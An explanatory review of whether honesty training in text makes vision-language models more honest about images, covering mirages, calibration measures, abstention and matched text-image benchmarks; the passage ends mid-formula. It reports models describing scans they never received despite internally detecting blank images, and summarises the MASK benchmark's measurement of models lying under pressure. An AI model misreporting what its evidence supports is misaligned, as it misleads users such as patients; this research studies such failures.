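# Whether honesty training in text carries over to what AI models report seeing and hearing

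## What honesty means when a model reports what it sees

A language model is honest when it reports what its information supports and acknowledges when that information is insufficient. Developers train for this mostly with text, such as factual questions, documents and arithmetic problems. Many of the same models now report on photographs, medical scans, video, speech and sensor readings, where this training may or may not make them more honest. Carry-over is the part of an honesty gain from text training that also appears when a model reports on images, sounds or sensor readings.

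Suppose a patient asks a chatbot what a chest X-ray shows, but the upload has failed. The honest reply is that there is no scan. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro often answered requests like this with a diagnosis, and that the leading models of late 2025 it tested described absent images without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. The paper calls this a mirage and distinguishes it from hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an image it did receive. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) also counts answers about the wrong image. Under this wider and more useful definition, a mirage is an answer given as if it were based on an image, when the image was absent or was not the one asked about.

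### Mistakes, guesses and contradictions

Some false statements about images are honest. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) includes a radiology question about what the opacities (pale patches) in front of the right kidney are. If a model has the right scan but mistakes a swallowed tablet for a calcium deposit, its answer is false but honest, because it reported what its information supported and the information was bad. Such errors still lower the model's truthfulness, which is how often its statements are true, regardless of why it makes errors.

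The real outputs were worse. Given the question with an unrelated picture, Aya-Vision-32B answered that, "based on the image provided", the patches appeared to be calcifications. Calcification may be a reasonable guess from the wording of the question, and it would be right for some patients, but the model presented it as an observation when it had not been shown the patches. With a blank image, the same model offered bowel gas, soft tissue and imaging artefacts as possibilities, hedging about what the patches were while still assuming they were there.

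Showing that a statement contradicts the model's own information is harder, because someone first has to find out what that information was. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, do this in text. They ask a model about a fact three times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They also raise the fact in a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, they count a lie; if the belief is false, they count an inaccuracy. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). The same procedure would work for an image. One could ask neutrally whether a tumour is still visible, then ask again as a patient who hopes it is gone.

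Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that test what information the activity contains. In all nine models they examined, a probe could distinguish a blank image from a real one with at least 99% accuracy, even when the model answered as though it had seen something. Hong and Quan do not call those answers lies, because a probe can show that a signal is present but not whether the model uses it in composing the answer.

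*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest system as one that accurately reports its beliefs about the world. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that honesty has no operational definition where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. Asking whether the information a model received supports its report avoids part of this problem. If a model describes a scan it never received, researchers can tell that the description is unsupported without knowing what the model believes.

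Honesty is also different from repeating the input. Friedl and Ward's running example is an AI weather reporter whose wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". Once a capable system learns of the jam, it will stop relaying the reading and estimate the wind from its other instruments or from how windy the place usually is. A camera with a dirty lens raises the same issue.

*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) splits honesty into self-knowledge (recognising the limits of what one knows) and self-expression (faithfully conveying it). Training could fail to carry over either one. A model that has both for written questions might lack self-knowledge for images, or it might have that self-knowledge and still write a confident answer.

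### How a picture reaches the language model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Most have three parts, as in the typical model that Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues describe in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026). An image encoder cuts the picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A small network called the projector (also "connector", "adapter" or "merger") pools each block of four neighbouring patches into one vector of the same length as those for text tokens, or pieces of words. The backbone, an ordinary language model, receives these vectors along with the question and writes the answer. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen2.5-VL, the image vectors sit in the backbone's context like the vector of any other token. The backbone never produces image tokens, and the training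 objective does not score it on them. The same network writes the model's reports about pictures and its answers to written questions.

Some models have no encoder. The 12-billion-parameter model in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, feeds raw patches of pixels into its backbone through a single matrix multiplication.

Text training usually comes first, image training second, and most of the honesty training last. The developers of Qwen3-VL started from their Qwen3 text models. According to Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), they first trained only the projector, on 67 billion tokens, with the encoder and backbone frozen, and then trained all three parts together on about 2.1 trillion tokens of mixed text, images and video. Next they trained the model on some 1.2 million worked examples of good responses, a third of them text only, and then, using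 text only, on the outputs of stronger models. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on text and images, which rewarded factual accuracy among other things. Native multimodal pretraining, which *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines as training one model from scratch on interleaved text and images, is the exception to this order.

The order matters because it determines which question about carry-over needs answering. If developers train a backbone to be honest before it has received any images, the question is whether that honesty survives image training and extends to the new input. If they give text-only honesty training to a finished vision-language model, the question is whether the honesty spreads to images. Qwen3-VL's text-only stage was of the second kind, though it aimed to improve reasoning. The Qwen Team found that it improved reasoning about images as well as text, which is encouraging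 for carry-over in general but doesn't show that honesty carries over.

### Honesty training in text

The simplest method teaches a model to write "I don't know". *R-Tuning* (2023) is the standard early version. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes its two steps as finding the questions that the model gets wrong, then training it on those questions with a refusal as the target. In the *R-Tuning* experiments, on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on the questions the models still answered. The method has since become routine. For Gemma 4, Google DeepMind included data that encourage hedging and refusals, and factuality scores improved with no loss elsewhere.

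In preference training, a person or another model judges which of two answers is better, and training makes the preferred answer more likely. If judges prefer an admission of ignorance to an invented fact, the model should learn to admit ignorance more often. But judges can only reward what looks true. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that relies on feedback about behaviour alone can be certain to yield an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct. A system that has learned to give whatever answer the evaluator would accept gets the same feedback as an honest one.

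Rewards for calibrated confidence rest on some arithmetic. Ordinary reinforcement learning pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a wild guess costs nothing and declining never pays. Now let a wrong answer cost λ and let declining earn 0. A model with a chance p of being right can expect p − λ(1 − p) from answering, and that is positive only when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with λ = 3, when it is more than 75% sure. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes this scheme and its limitation, that each λ fixes a single threshold. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) therefore trains a family of models, one for each level of risk.

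The alternative is to have the model state its confidence and to reward it for stating the right number. (Confidence that a model puts into words or figures is verbalized confidence, as opposed to the probabilities it computes.) Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, pay 1 or 0 for correctness and subtract the squared gap between the stated confidence q and that 1 or 0. A wrong answer at 90% confidence then scores −0.81, and a wrong answer at 10% only −0.01. Averaged over many questions on which the chance of being right is p, the reward works out to

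p² − (q − p)².

The second term is smallest when q = p, so the model gets the highest reward by reporting its confidence honestly. The first term grows with p, so the model gains nothing by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting low confidence in it. The two approaches are closely related. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that averaging an answer-or-decline reward over all thresholds gives a scoring rule that also rewards honest confidence most.

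Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter text model this way on questions with supporting paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, which is reasonably comparable to leaving out a scan.

### Scoring confidence and silence

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, usually ten, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the answers, and a perfect score is zero.

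Say a model gives 100 answers. It states 90% confidence for 60 of them and gets 42 right, which is 70%. It states 60% for the other 40 and gets 22 right, which is 55%. Then

ECE = 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

This model got 64 answers right in all, so if it had stated 64% confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero, but its confidence would not have helped a user decide which answers to trust. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A constant 64% scores 0.5, the same as chance. The model in the example scores about 0.58, so besides being overconfident, it is poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

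By these measures, the training by Damani and colleagues worked very well on the kind of question it used. ECE was 0.53 for the untrained model, 0.37 after ordinary right-or-wrong rewards and 0.03 after the calibration reward, with almost the same accuracy as ordinary rewards (62.1% against 63.0%). On six other sets of text questions, ECE fell from 0.40 to 0.21. Much of the gain did not carry over even to other text questions, so if the gain is also smaller on images, the images may not be the cause.

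Abstention is declining to answer because the evidence does not settle the question. False abstention is declining a question that the evidence does settle. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) calls this "wrong abstention" and contrasts it with "missed abstention", where a model should have declined but gave a confident but unsupported account instead. A false abstention can also be an honest mistake. In some of the paper's cases, the model hallucinated the contents of a clip that had nothing wrong with it, then declined because of what it had hallucinated.

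Testing only whether a model refuses unanswerable questions is risky, because a model may also refuse answerable ones. *MoHoBench* consists of 12,158 questions that cannot be answered from the accompanying images, and its main measure of honesty is the refusal rate. A program that refused everything would score 100%. Zhu and colleagues separately grade the reasons for refusing and the helpfulness of the response, but without answerable questions, the benchmark cannot detect false abstention.

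### What a direct test of carry-over needs

The test requires measuring the same model before and after text-only honesty training. It needs matched pairs of questions, with one version in text and the other as an image. Each format must include a mix of questions that can and cannot be answered from the evidence given.

Parts of a matched test in text and images already exist. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a set in which the same mathematical function appears as a drawn graph or as an equation. To study unanswerable questions, Ahmed and colleagues keep the question fixed and pair it with the right image, an all-black image, a different image of the same kind, or an image from another field. A text version is easy to make, using the right patient's written report, an empty page, another patient's report, and a page about something else.

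Questions with the same content can be harder for a model in one format than in another. If a model reads equations better than graphs, it should be less confident about the graphs, so its stated confidence has to be compared with its accuracy in the same format. Reports of expected calibration error (ECE) should also include the abstention rate, because a model that declines all the hard questions is scored only on the easier ones.

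In a hypothetical example, a model abstains on 20% of unanswerable questions before training, whether they are posed in text or with images. After training on text, it abstains on 80% of the text versions and 35% of the image versions. The gain is 60 percentage points in text and 15 with images, so a quarter of the text gain carried over.

Even that quarter could be misleading. Suppose, again with invented figures, that false abstention on answerable image questions rose from 5% to 20% over the same period, also 15 points. The model would then be declining more often whenever there is a picture, without getting better at noticing when the picture fails to answer the question. A single training run would also be weak evidence, because false abstention can vary a good deal by chance. After Ahmed and colleagues trained models directly on blank and wrong images, it ranged from 3.5% to 25% across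 four runs of one model that differed only in their random seed.

The text score matters as much as the image score. If the image score rises from 20% to 35% and the text score also rises only from 20% to 35%, all of the gain has carried over and the training was weak. The image score would be just as low if the training had worked well in text but carried over poorly. When the text score is low too, the model may never have learned to be honest in text, so the image score can't show whether that honesty transfers. A benchmark made up only of images therefore cannot measure carry-over, however well designed it is.

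A high image score is no easier to interpret without the "before" measurement. The Qwen3-VL models that Hong and Quan tested declined to answer questions about blank images in 93 to 98% of cases, which is excellent behaviour. But most of the models' training included both text and images, so we can't tell from the score how much of this behaviour came from each.

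## Theoretical reasons to expect carry-over, and reasons to doubt it

The model uses the same backbone to generate every reply, so any change that text training has made to when it answers "I can't tell" is still present when the input is an image. The doubts are mostly about whether an image triggers the changed behavior.

### The case for carry-over

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, studied how far models use the same components for text and images. They wrote text and image versions of five tasks, such as counting the bananas in a list or in a picture, and found the set of components (the circuit) that each of three models used for each version. They then divided each circuit into the parts that read the data, read the question and produce the answer. When they replaced the question-reading or answer-producing part with its counterpart from the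 other version's circuit, the circuit worked about as well as before. When they replaced the data-reading part, the circuit did no better than randomly chosen components.

This is encouraging if the components that produce the answer also determine whether the model answers or declines. But the two circuits did the same job with largely different components, sharing only 18% on average, and even their answer-producing parts overlapped by only 38%. Training on text could therefore change the components used for text without changing their counterparts for images. The tasks also had one-word answers, so they do not show which components determine whether a model declines.

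Evidence also suggests that images and words end up in the same form inside the backbone. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) found that a model's internal vectors for an image resemble those for its caption, although training never directly rewarded the resemblance. According to *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026), in models that place image vectors in the text sequence, the two kinds of vector start apart and merge by the final layers. In models that inject the image separately at each layer, the vectors stay apart throughout, so one would expect less carry-over.

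The early layers are a problem for this argument. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports that image vectors already carry rich meaning when they enter the backbone and occupy their own regions of the space, whereas word vectors acquire their meaning gradually. If the backbone computes whether to decline in its late layers, image and word vectors will be much alike by then, but they won't be if it does so in its early layers.

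Finally, declining to answer may be a general habit of checking whether the context supplies what a question needs, and other habits do transfer from text to images. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Reasoner*, took Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an already trained vision-language model, and trained it to reason at length using text alone. Its score rose from 47.6% to 53.3% on MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, and from 38.3% to 42.5% on MMMU-Pro, an image benchmark. The image gain was roughly three quarters of the text gain in percentage points, but the benchmarks contain different questions, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

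Developers now rely on this effect. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes fine-tuning on text alone to activate visual reasoning and tool use. In preliminary experiments, this worked better than fine-tuning on text and images. The Kimi Team thinks this is because earlier joint training had already linked images to text. *Mage-VL* (2026) also used text alone in place of text and images, with a smaller training budget. It reports gains across 24 image benchmarks, with about half as many steps of reinforcement learning afterwards.

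However, the Kimi Team also found that after text-only fine-tuning, visual inputs were "sometimes ignored", and the team needed reinforcement learning on visual tasks to correct this. This is a serious defect for honesty, because a model that has learned to reason fluently about pictures without using them may be more persuasive without being more honest.

*Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for caution. The researchers trained language models on different mixtures of text, attached image encoders, and asked for explained answers to visual problems. Raising the proportion of code in the text from 0% to 100% made the explanations more than six times as long, but the share that a judge model rated logically sound rose only from 4.5% to 9.5%. The models picked up the style of careful reasoning much more than its soundness. Hedging could carry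 over in the same way, leaving a model that says "it is hard to be certain" about every picture, even the clear ones.

### The case against carry-over

A model's recall of facts can depend on whether their subject is shown in a picture or named in text. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 vision-language models by showing them pictures of things such as the Perito Moreno Glacier and asking for facts about them. After excluding cases where a model misidentified the picture, the researchers put the same questions to its text-only backbone, with the thing named. Eleven of the 14 models recalled fewer facts from pictures than their backbones did from names. LLaVA-MORE-8B answered 23% of the questions correctly, against 41% for its backbone.

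The weaker models seem to have lost accuracy because they recognized pictured things too late to look up facts about them. A backbone looks up facts about a named thing in its early layers, but these models recognized a pictured thing only in the middle layers. When Venhoff and colleagues copied the early-layer outputs from a text run into an image run, they recovered 35% of the lost accuracy, compared with 16% when they copied them to random positions.

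If text training had taught LLaVA-MORE-8B to state 41% confidence on such questions, it would be perfectly calibrated in text but 18 points overconfident with pictures, even though it had identified every picture correctly. This objection is weaker for models with more image training. Gemma 3 showed no loss, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did slightly better with pictures. Step-by-step reasoning also raised Pixtral-Large's score from 56% to 71%, one point below its backbone under the same instructions.

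Models can learn facts from text more easily than they can learn about perception. In experiments by Han and colleagues, more reasoning-heavy text improved visual reasoning with all three image encoders they tried, but results on perception varied with the encoder and depended more on training with images. A model can learn from text that it should admit when something is too small to see, but not how small a crack its own encoder can resolve.

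A finished language model may also forget earlier habits when developers train it on images, because the training changes the weights that hold them. *Locate-then-Merge* (2025) measured Llama 3 and Mistral before and after such training and found lower accuracy on most text benchmarks, with especially large drops in school mathematics and science. Restoring the old weights made the models much worse on images.

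*Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* (2024) found little or no forgetting in backbones that had already learned to follow instructions, probably because instructions about images resemble instructions about text. This result is not enough to show that honesty would survive too, because image training gives a model constant practice in following instructions but hardly any in declining to answer.

 

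Forgetting also matters less when the honesty training comes last, as it usually does. Developers can also spread images through pretraining to limit forgetting. With total amounts of text and images held fixed, the Kimi Team's model scored 45.5 on text knowledge when images were introduced early, at 10% of the mix, and 43.1 when they were introduced late, at 50%. But small changes made after honesty training can still damage it. Ahmed and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline, then retrained only its projector and left the backbone unchanged, and the model stopped declining on wrong images.

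The content of image datasets is probably a bigger obstacle than forgetting. *Continual Instruction Tuning for Large Multimodal Models* (2023) describes a model that, after training on captions of pictures containing writing, tended to describe objects as having words on them when they had none. The captions could all have been accurate and still taught it that captions mention words. Similarly, if every question in a dataset can be answered from its picture, a model can learn that questions about pictures always have answers. In one experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, fine-tuning only on correctly matched pictures raised the mirage rate from 45% to 96%.

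### How little the image may matter to the training loss

Ahmed and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of why ordinary training permits mirages. Each training example consists of an image V, a question Q and an answer A. Given a particular image v and question q, the model assigns a probability p(a | q, v) to each possible answer a. The standard loss is the average of −log p for the correct answers, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. The loss on an example is 0 bits if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 100%, 1 bit if it gave 50%, and 6.6 bits if it gave 1%.

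The best possible model gives each answer its true probability in light of both the question and the image. Its average loss is H(A|Q,V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains when one knows both. (H stands for entropy, and the bar means "given".) The best model that ignores the image can use only the question, so its loss is H(A|Q). The difference is

H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V) = I(A;V|Q).

The first proposition is that ignoring the image increases a model's loss by exactly I(A;V|Q), the conditional mutual information between answer and image given the question. This is how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known.

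Take a yes/no question whose answer the image settles. H(A|Q,V) is then zero, and the image adds all the uncertainty that the wording leaves. If the wording alone predicts the answer with probability p, that is

I = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.9, the sum is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits.

| How often the wording alone predicts the answer | What the image adds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
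| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |

In the last case, a model that never looks is only 0.08 bits per question worse than a perfect one. About four fifths of that gap comes from the 1% of questions with misleading wording.

Some real datasets are close to this. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on a set of chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed, and it beat both the leading multimodal models and radiologists on held-out questions. Across the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues examined, supplying the image raised accuracy by between 1 percentage point, on expert medical questions, and 77 points, on scanned documents. These gains suggest that the argument is much stronger for some kinds of image than for others, although they are not estimates of I(A;V|Q).

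The proposition shows that a low loss cannot rule out a model that ignores the image. Reading the image is still the better strategy as long as it adds anything, and Ahmed and colleagues say that the proposition does not show that training selects a model that ignores it. They suspect that training leans towards the text because the backbone starts out so good at it, but that is a further claim about optimization.

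A model that ignores the image can still be honest if it guesses from the wording of the question and says that it is guessing. But the target answer in the training data is "yes" rather than "probably, judging by the question", so the loss does not reward the admission.

### What a model does when there is no image

The second proposition applies even to a model that reads every image perfectly. Ordinary training data contain no examples with a missing or mismatched image, so the loss does not depend on how the model would respond to one. Two models that behave identically on the training examples have the same loss, even if one declines to answer when the image is missing and the other invents a tumour.

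The model must still produce something. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it averages its answers over the images that usually accompany such a question:

p(a | q, ∅) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv ≈ p(a | q, v\*).

Here ∅ is the missing image, p̂(v | q) is the probability of image v given question q that the model learned in training, and v\* is the most likely image. The approximation holds if one kind of image is much more likely than the others. If asked where the fracture is, a model would in effect fill in the kind of X-ray that usually accompanies such questions, which shows a fracture, and describe it.

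This would explain why invented findings tend to be alarming. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model diagnosed disease more often overall, and heart attacks and melanoma came up often. People take and publish medical images largely because something is wrong, so a typical image is more likely to show something worrying.

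The same pattern could arise without any filled-in image if the words of the question suggest a disease. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose in *Mirage Probes* that some mirages rest on a false image inside the model and others come straight from the text. They expect that removing textual clues from datasets would reduce only the second kind. They present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it causally.

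The proof shows that training leaves a gap, but the filled-in image is an assumption about how models generalize. Honesty training in text could in principle fill that gap. Damani and colleagues trained their model on questions with the relevant paragraphs missing. If a backbone treats a black rectangle like a missing paragraph, it should become less confident, and nothing in the proposition rules this out. But if this habit doesn't carry over to images, ordinary image training won't correct the failure, because it never tests for it.

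### Four places where honesty can fail

Suppose a wrist X-ray shows a hairline fracture, and a model reports with 95% confidence that the wrist is intact. The failure could lie in any of four places, and text training would help with some more than others.

The encoder may lose the crack, so the vectors it passes to the backbone look like those of a healthy wrist. Reporting a healthy wrist is then an honest mistake, and text training can't recover the missing detail. If this is the cause, errors should increase as details get smaller and decrease when someone enlarges the relevant part of the picture. Feedback on X-rays could still teach the model to be less confident about fine cracks in general.

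The backbone may fail to detect the loss, even if the vectors carry signs that the picture is too blurred to settle the question. A habit of declining when evidence is missing would then not be triggered. In that case, practice with blurred pictures should help, but practice with text should do little. Nikankin and colleagues found that image vectors come to resemble the corresponding words only in later layers, after the backbone has already passed information from them to the rest of the prompt. This delay could cause such a failure.

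The backbone may detect the loss without the model reporting it. Text training is most likely to carry over in this case, because the model only has to learn to report what it has already detected. An instruction that permits declining should also make a large difference. Hong and Quan's probe results on blank images fit this account but do not prove it.

The model may instead apply a confidence habit from text that doesn't fit images. For example, it might state 95% confidence about X-rays because it is right 95% of the time about written radiology reports, even though it is right about X-rays only 70% of the time. Its confidence could still separate right answers from wrong ones, so AUROC would stay high while expected calibration error rose. Adjusting its stated confidence using a modest set of labelled images should correct most of this error. The model can also be too cautious, if it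 learned to decline hard written questions and now declines questions about pictures it reads well.

Probing the model at two points and checking its stated confidence would help distinguish these failures. The table lists the expected results when a picture is too poor to determine the answer.

| Where honesty fails | Probe on the encoder's output | Probe on the backbone | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
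| The encoder loses the detail | Finds no sign of a problem | Finds no sign of a problem | Stays high |
| The backbone does not register the loss | Detects the problem | Finds no sign of a problem | Stays high |
| The backbone registers it but does not say so | Detects the problem | Detects the problem | Stays high |
| A confidence habit from text no longer fits | Detects the problem | Detects the problem | Changes, but by the wrong amount |

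Several of these failures can occur together, and the choice of test affects which ones show up. A blank image has no detail for the encoder to lose and is easy to recognize as blank. A model that has learned from text to admit missing evidence might therefore do very well on blank images and still be overconfident about a blurred scan.

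## Comparisons of the same model on matched text and images

The most direct way to compare honesty in the two formats is to give a model the same problem as a picture and as text, and ask how confident it is each time. Xuan and colleagues did this with IsoBench, a set of problems in mathematics, games, science and algorithms that come in both forms. One task is to work out how much can flow through a network from one point to another. The model gets either a drawing of the network labelled with each link's capacity, or a table of those capacities. It reasons step by step, then gives an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%.

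Twelve of the 14 models had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) on pictures than on text. The table gives the results for three of those twelve and for o3, one of the two exceptions.

| Model | Accuracy on images | Accuracy on text | ECE on images | ECE on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.2% | 85.9% | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.7% | 78.2% | 0.431 | 0.200 |
| o1 | 69.0% | 87.2% | 0.265 | 0.109 |
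| o3 | 79.5% | 89.7% | 0.037 | 0.081 |

Xuan and colleagues correctly conclude that most models are worse calibrated when they reason about images. However, all four models were also less accurate on images, which limits what can be concluded from this difference.

### How lower accuracy raises calibration error

Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every question. If it gets 85% of the text problems and 60% of the picture problems right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05 on text and 0.30 on images. The error is six times larger on images, even though the model reports its confidence the same way in both. The model doesn't track its own accuracy on either kind of problem, and its error on text is small only because its accuracy there happens to be close to 90%.

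Real models can come close to this. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 questions about photographs. The model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the words in its answers, stayed at about 99.9%, but it answered 55.6% of the questions correctly. Its calibration error was therefore almost equal to its error rate.

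The IsoBench models look similar. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That would put GPT-4.1's average confidence at 97% on images and 99% on text, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's at 97% and 98%. These figures are upper limits, because a model may be underconfident at some levels. However, Xuan and colleagues found most models overconfident across a wide range of levels on another test. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was 24.5 percentage points less accurate on images than on text but, by this estimate, only about 1.4 points less confident.

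The games problems are a useful check because they were hard in both forms. GPT-4.1 got 51.0% of them right from text, with an ECE of 0.460, and 45.4% right from pictures, with an ECE of 0.520, so it was badly overconfident on hard text problems too. In mathematics it got 99.2% of the text problems right and had an ECE of 0.007, but almost any confident model that made so few mistakes would have a similarly low ECE. The low ECE on text as a whole is due in large part to easy problems, so it is weak evidence about whether the model had any honesty about its confidence to carry over.

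Other results fit the same explanation. In a separate test on university-level questions with pictures, Xuan and colleagues moved the question text into the image. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 5.5 points and its ECE rose by 0.052. The changes were 6.0 points and 0.058 for o1, and 4.1 points and 0.039 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Qwen2-VL-7B, the other exception on IsoBench, was the only model that was more accurate on pictures than on text (49.2% against 44.2%), and its ECE was also lower on pictures (0.389 against 0.470).

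The confound can also make a model's results on images look better relative to its results on text, as it seems to have done with o3. On text mathematics, o3 got 99.3% of the answers right but had an ECE of 0.075. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, almost all of that error must be underconfidence, and o3's average confidence must have been about 92% or 93%. This underconfidence on easy text helps explain why o3's ECE was higher on text than on images.

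But o3 came closest in these results to calibration that holds across formats. On the games problems, it got 52.5% right from pictures and 63.2% from text, with an ECE of only 0.162 and 0.106 respectively. To get such low figures, it must have lowered its confidence a good deal on hard problems in both formats, which the other models did not do. Xuan and colleagues suggest that o3's training to reason with images is the cause. That seems plausible, although o4-mini, the other model with such training, still had a higher ECE on images (0.110) than on text (0.058). OpenAI has not published enough about the training to show whether honesty learned from text played any part.

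AUROC seems a better measure here because it ignores the overall level of confidence. Across all of IsoBench, GPT-4.1 scored 0.569 on images and 0.773 on text. The gap was much smaller within each subject, and in mathematics it was reversed (0.610 on images, 0.470 on text). Much of the overall gap probably comes from the mix of problems. Most of GPT-4.1's mistakes on text were in games, so it could score well just by being a little less confident about games. Its mistakes on images were spread more widely across subjects.

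A sharper test would look at the problems that a model solves from text but gets wrong from the picture, which benchmark-wide averages don't separate out. If the model is less confident about those pictures than about the ones it solves, its confidence partly reflects whether it can read them.

The same arithmetic applies when text is the harder format. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, asked LLaVA-1.5-7B questions about photographs, then replaced each photograph with a written description. Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 72.3%, and ECE rose from 0.088 to 0.254. The researchers attribute the rise in ECE more to the missing image than to lost detail, because ECE fell to 0.149 when they gave the model a new picture generated from the description. But accuracy also recovered to 84.4%, so the model may have been about equally confident in all three conditions.

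Their comparison of LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna, its text-only backbone, is harder to explain away. On written exam questions, Vicuna got 53.9% right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.201, and LLaVA got 39.8% right with an ECE of 0.420. ECE rose by more than accuracy fell, so image training seems to have made the model more confident as well as less accurate, even on text. But with two other ways of calculating confidence, ECE rose by less than accuracy fell. LLaVA-1.5 is also an old model, and none of these measures used confidence it stated in words.

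A model could achieve a low ECE on images without checking its work on each problem, by learning how often it is right on each kind of problem and stating that figure. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested this on Qwen3-VL-4B, which described each picture before answering. When they replaced its description with a different one, its confidence hardly changed in about 40% of comparisons. In a version of the model with extra calibration training, this figure was 82–90%. The picture was still available, so the model could reasonably have relied on that. But in most comparisons its confidence also hardly changed when they replaced the answer, so it is hard to see how that confidence could be well founded.

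### Results on newer models

GPT-4.1 and o1 are now old models. The closest follow-up on 2026 models is *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026), which tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on two IsoBench tasks, though it did not measure ECE. The researchers gave a model a problem in one form and asked for its answer, the answer it would give if it also had the other form, and whether what it had was enough to settle the question. They then supplied the other form and checked.

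The median share of answers that changed was 34.4% on the network-flow task and 7.4% on a task about whether a function is even or odd. The models' median prediction for this share was 0% on both tasks.

The models were right in one sense, because the two forms contain the same information and a perfect reader would not need the second. But they failed to predict that they would read the two forms differently. When they had both forms of the even-or-odd problems, their answers matched the text-based answer but not the picture-based one in 17.9% of cases, and the reverse in 0.9%. The models seem to have relied mostly on the text when the two disagreed, although they rarely said that the picture alone would have led them to a different answer.

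Asking for these reports lowered accuracy on the network-flow task by 18.4 points in open-weight models that had both forms. The gap between predicted and actual changes remained when Javadov and colleagues used the same prompt on both sides of the comparison. They ran most models without extended reasoning, but two small models they also tested with it gave much the same results.

They also tested the models on film posters and plot summaries, which do contain different information. Often one of them alone is not enough to identify the film's genres, and a model should flag this. Supplying the missing item changed a median of 70.1% of answers, but the models had flagged only 13.9% of those cases as lacking evidence. When they did flag a case, the answer changed 77.6% of the time.

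Newer models still tend to be less accurate on images than on text, so the confound remains. *TokenSwap* (2026) reports that every model it tested lost accuracy when pictures replaced some of the words in a problem. The loss was 13.5 points with one picture and about 20 with more. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reports that training a model on images of text, paired with its own reasoning about the plain-text versions, raised its accuracy on the images to at least the level of text. If a model always states 90% confidence, such training could sharply reduce its ECE on images without making it any more honest about them.

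### Hidden outcomes and impossible questions

Confidence is only part of honesty, and it can change separately from abstention. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, step-by-step reasoning prompts brought most models' abstention closer to human judgement but made the probabilities they computed more overconfident. Researchers therefore need to test abstention separately on matched text and images.

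In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) used a physics simulator to build 1,404 pairs of cases, each with one question that the model can answer from a video and one that it can't. In half of the pairs, the video is changed so that it no longer shows the answer, either because a wall hides the outcome or because the clip ends before an unpredictable event, such as a die roll, has finished. In the other half, the video stays the same and the question is changed to one that is impossible to answer.

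The score rewards a model only if it can do both parts of the task:

score = accuracy × (correct abstention − false abstention),

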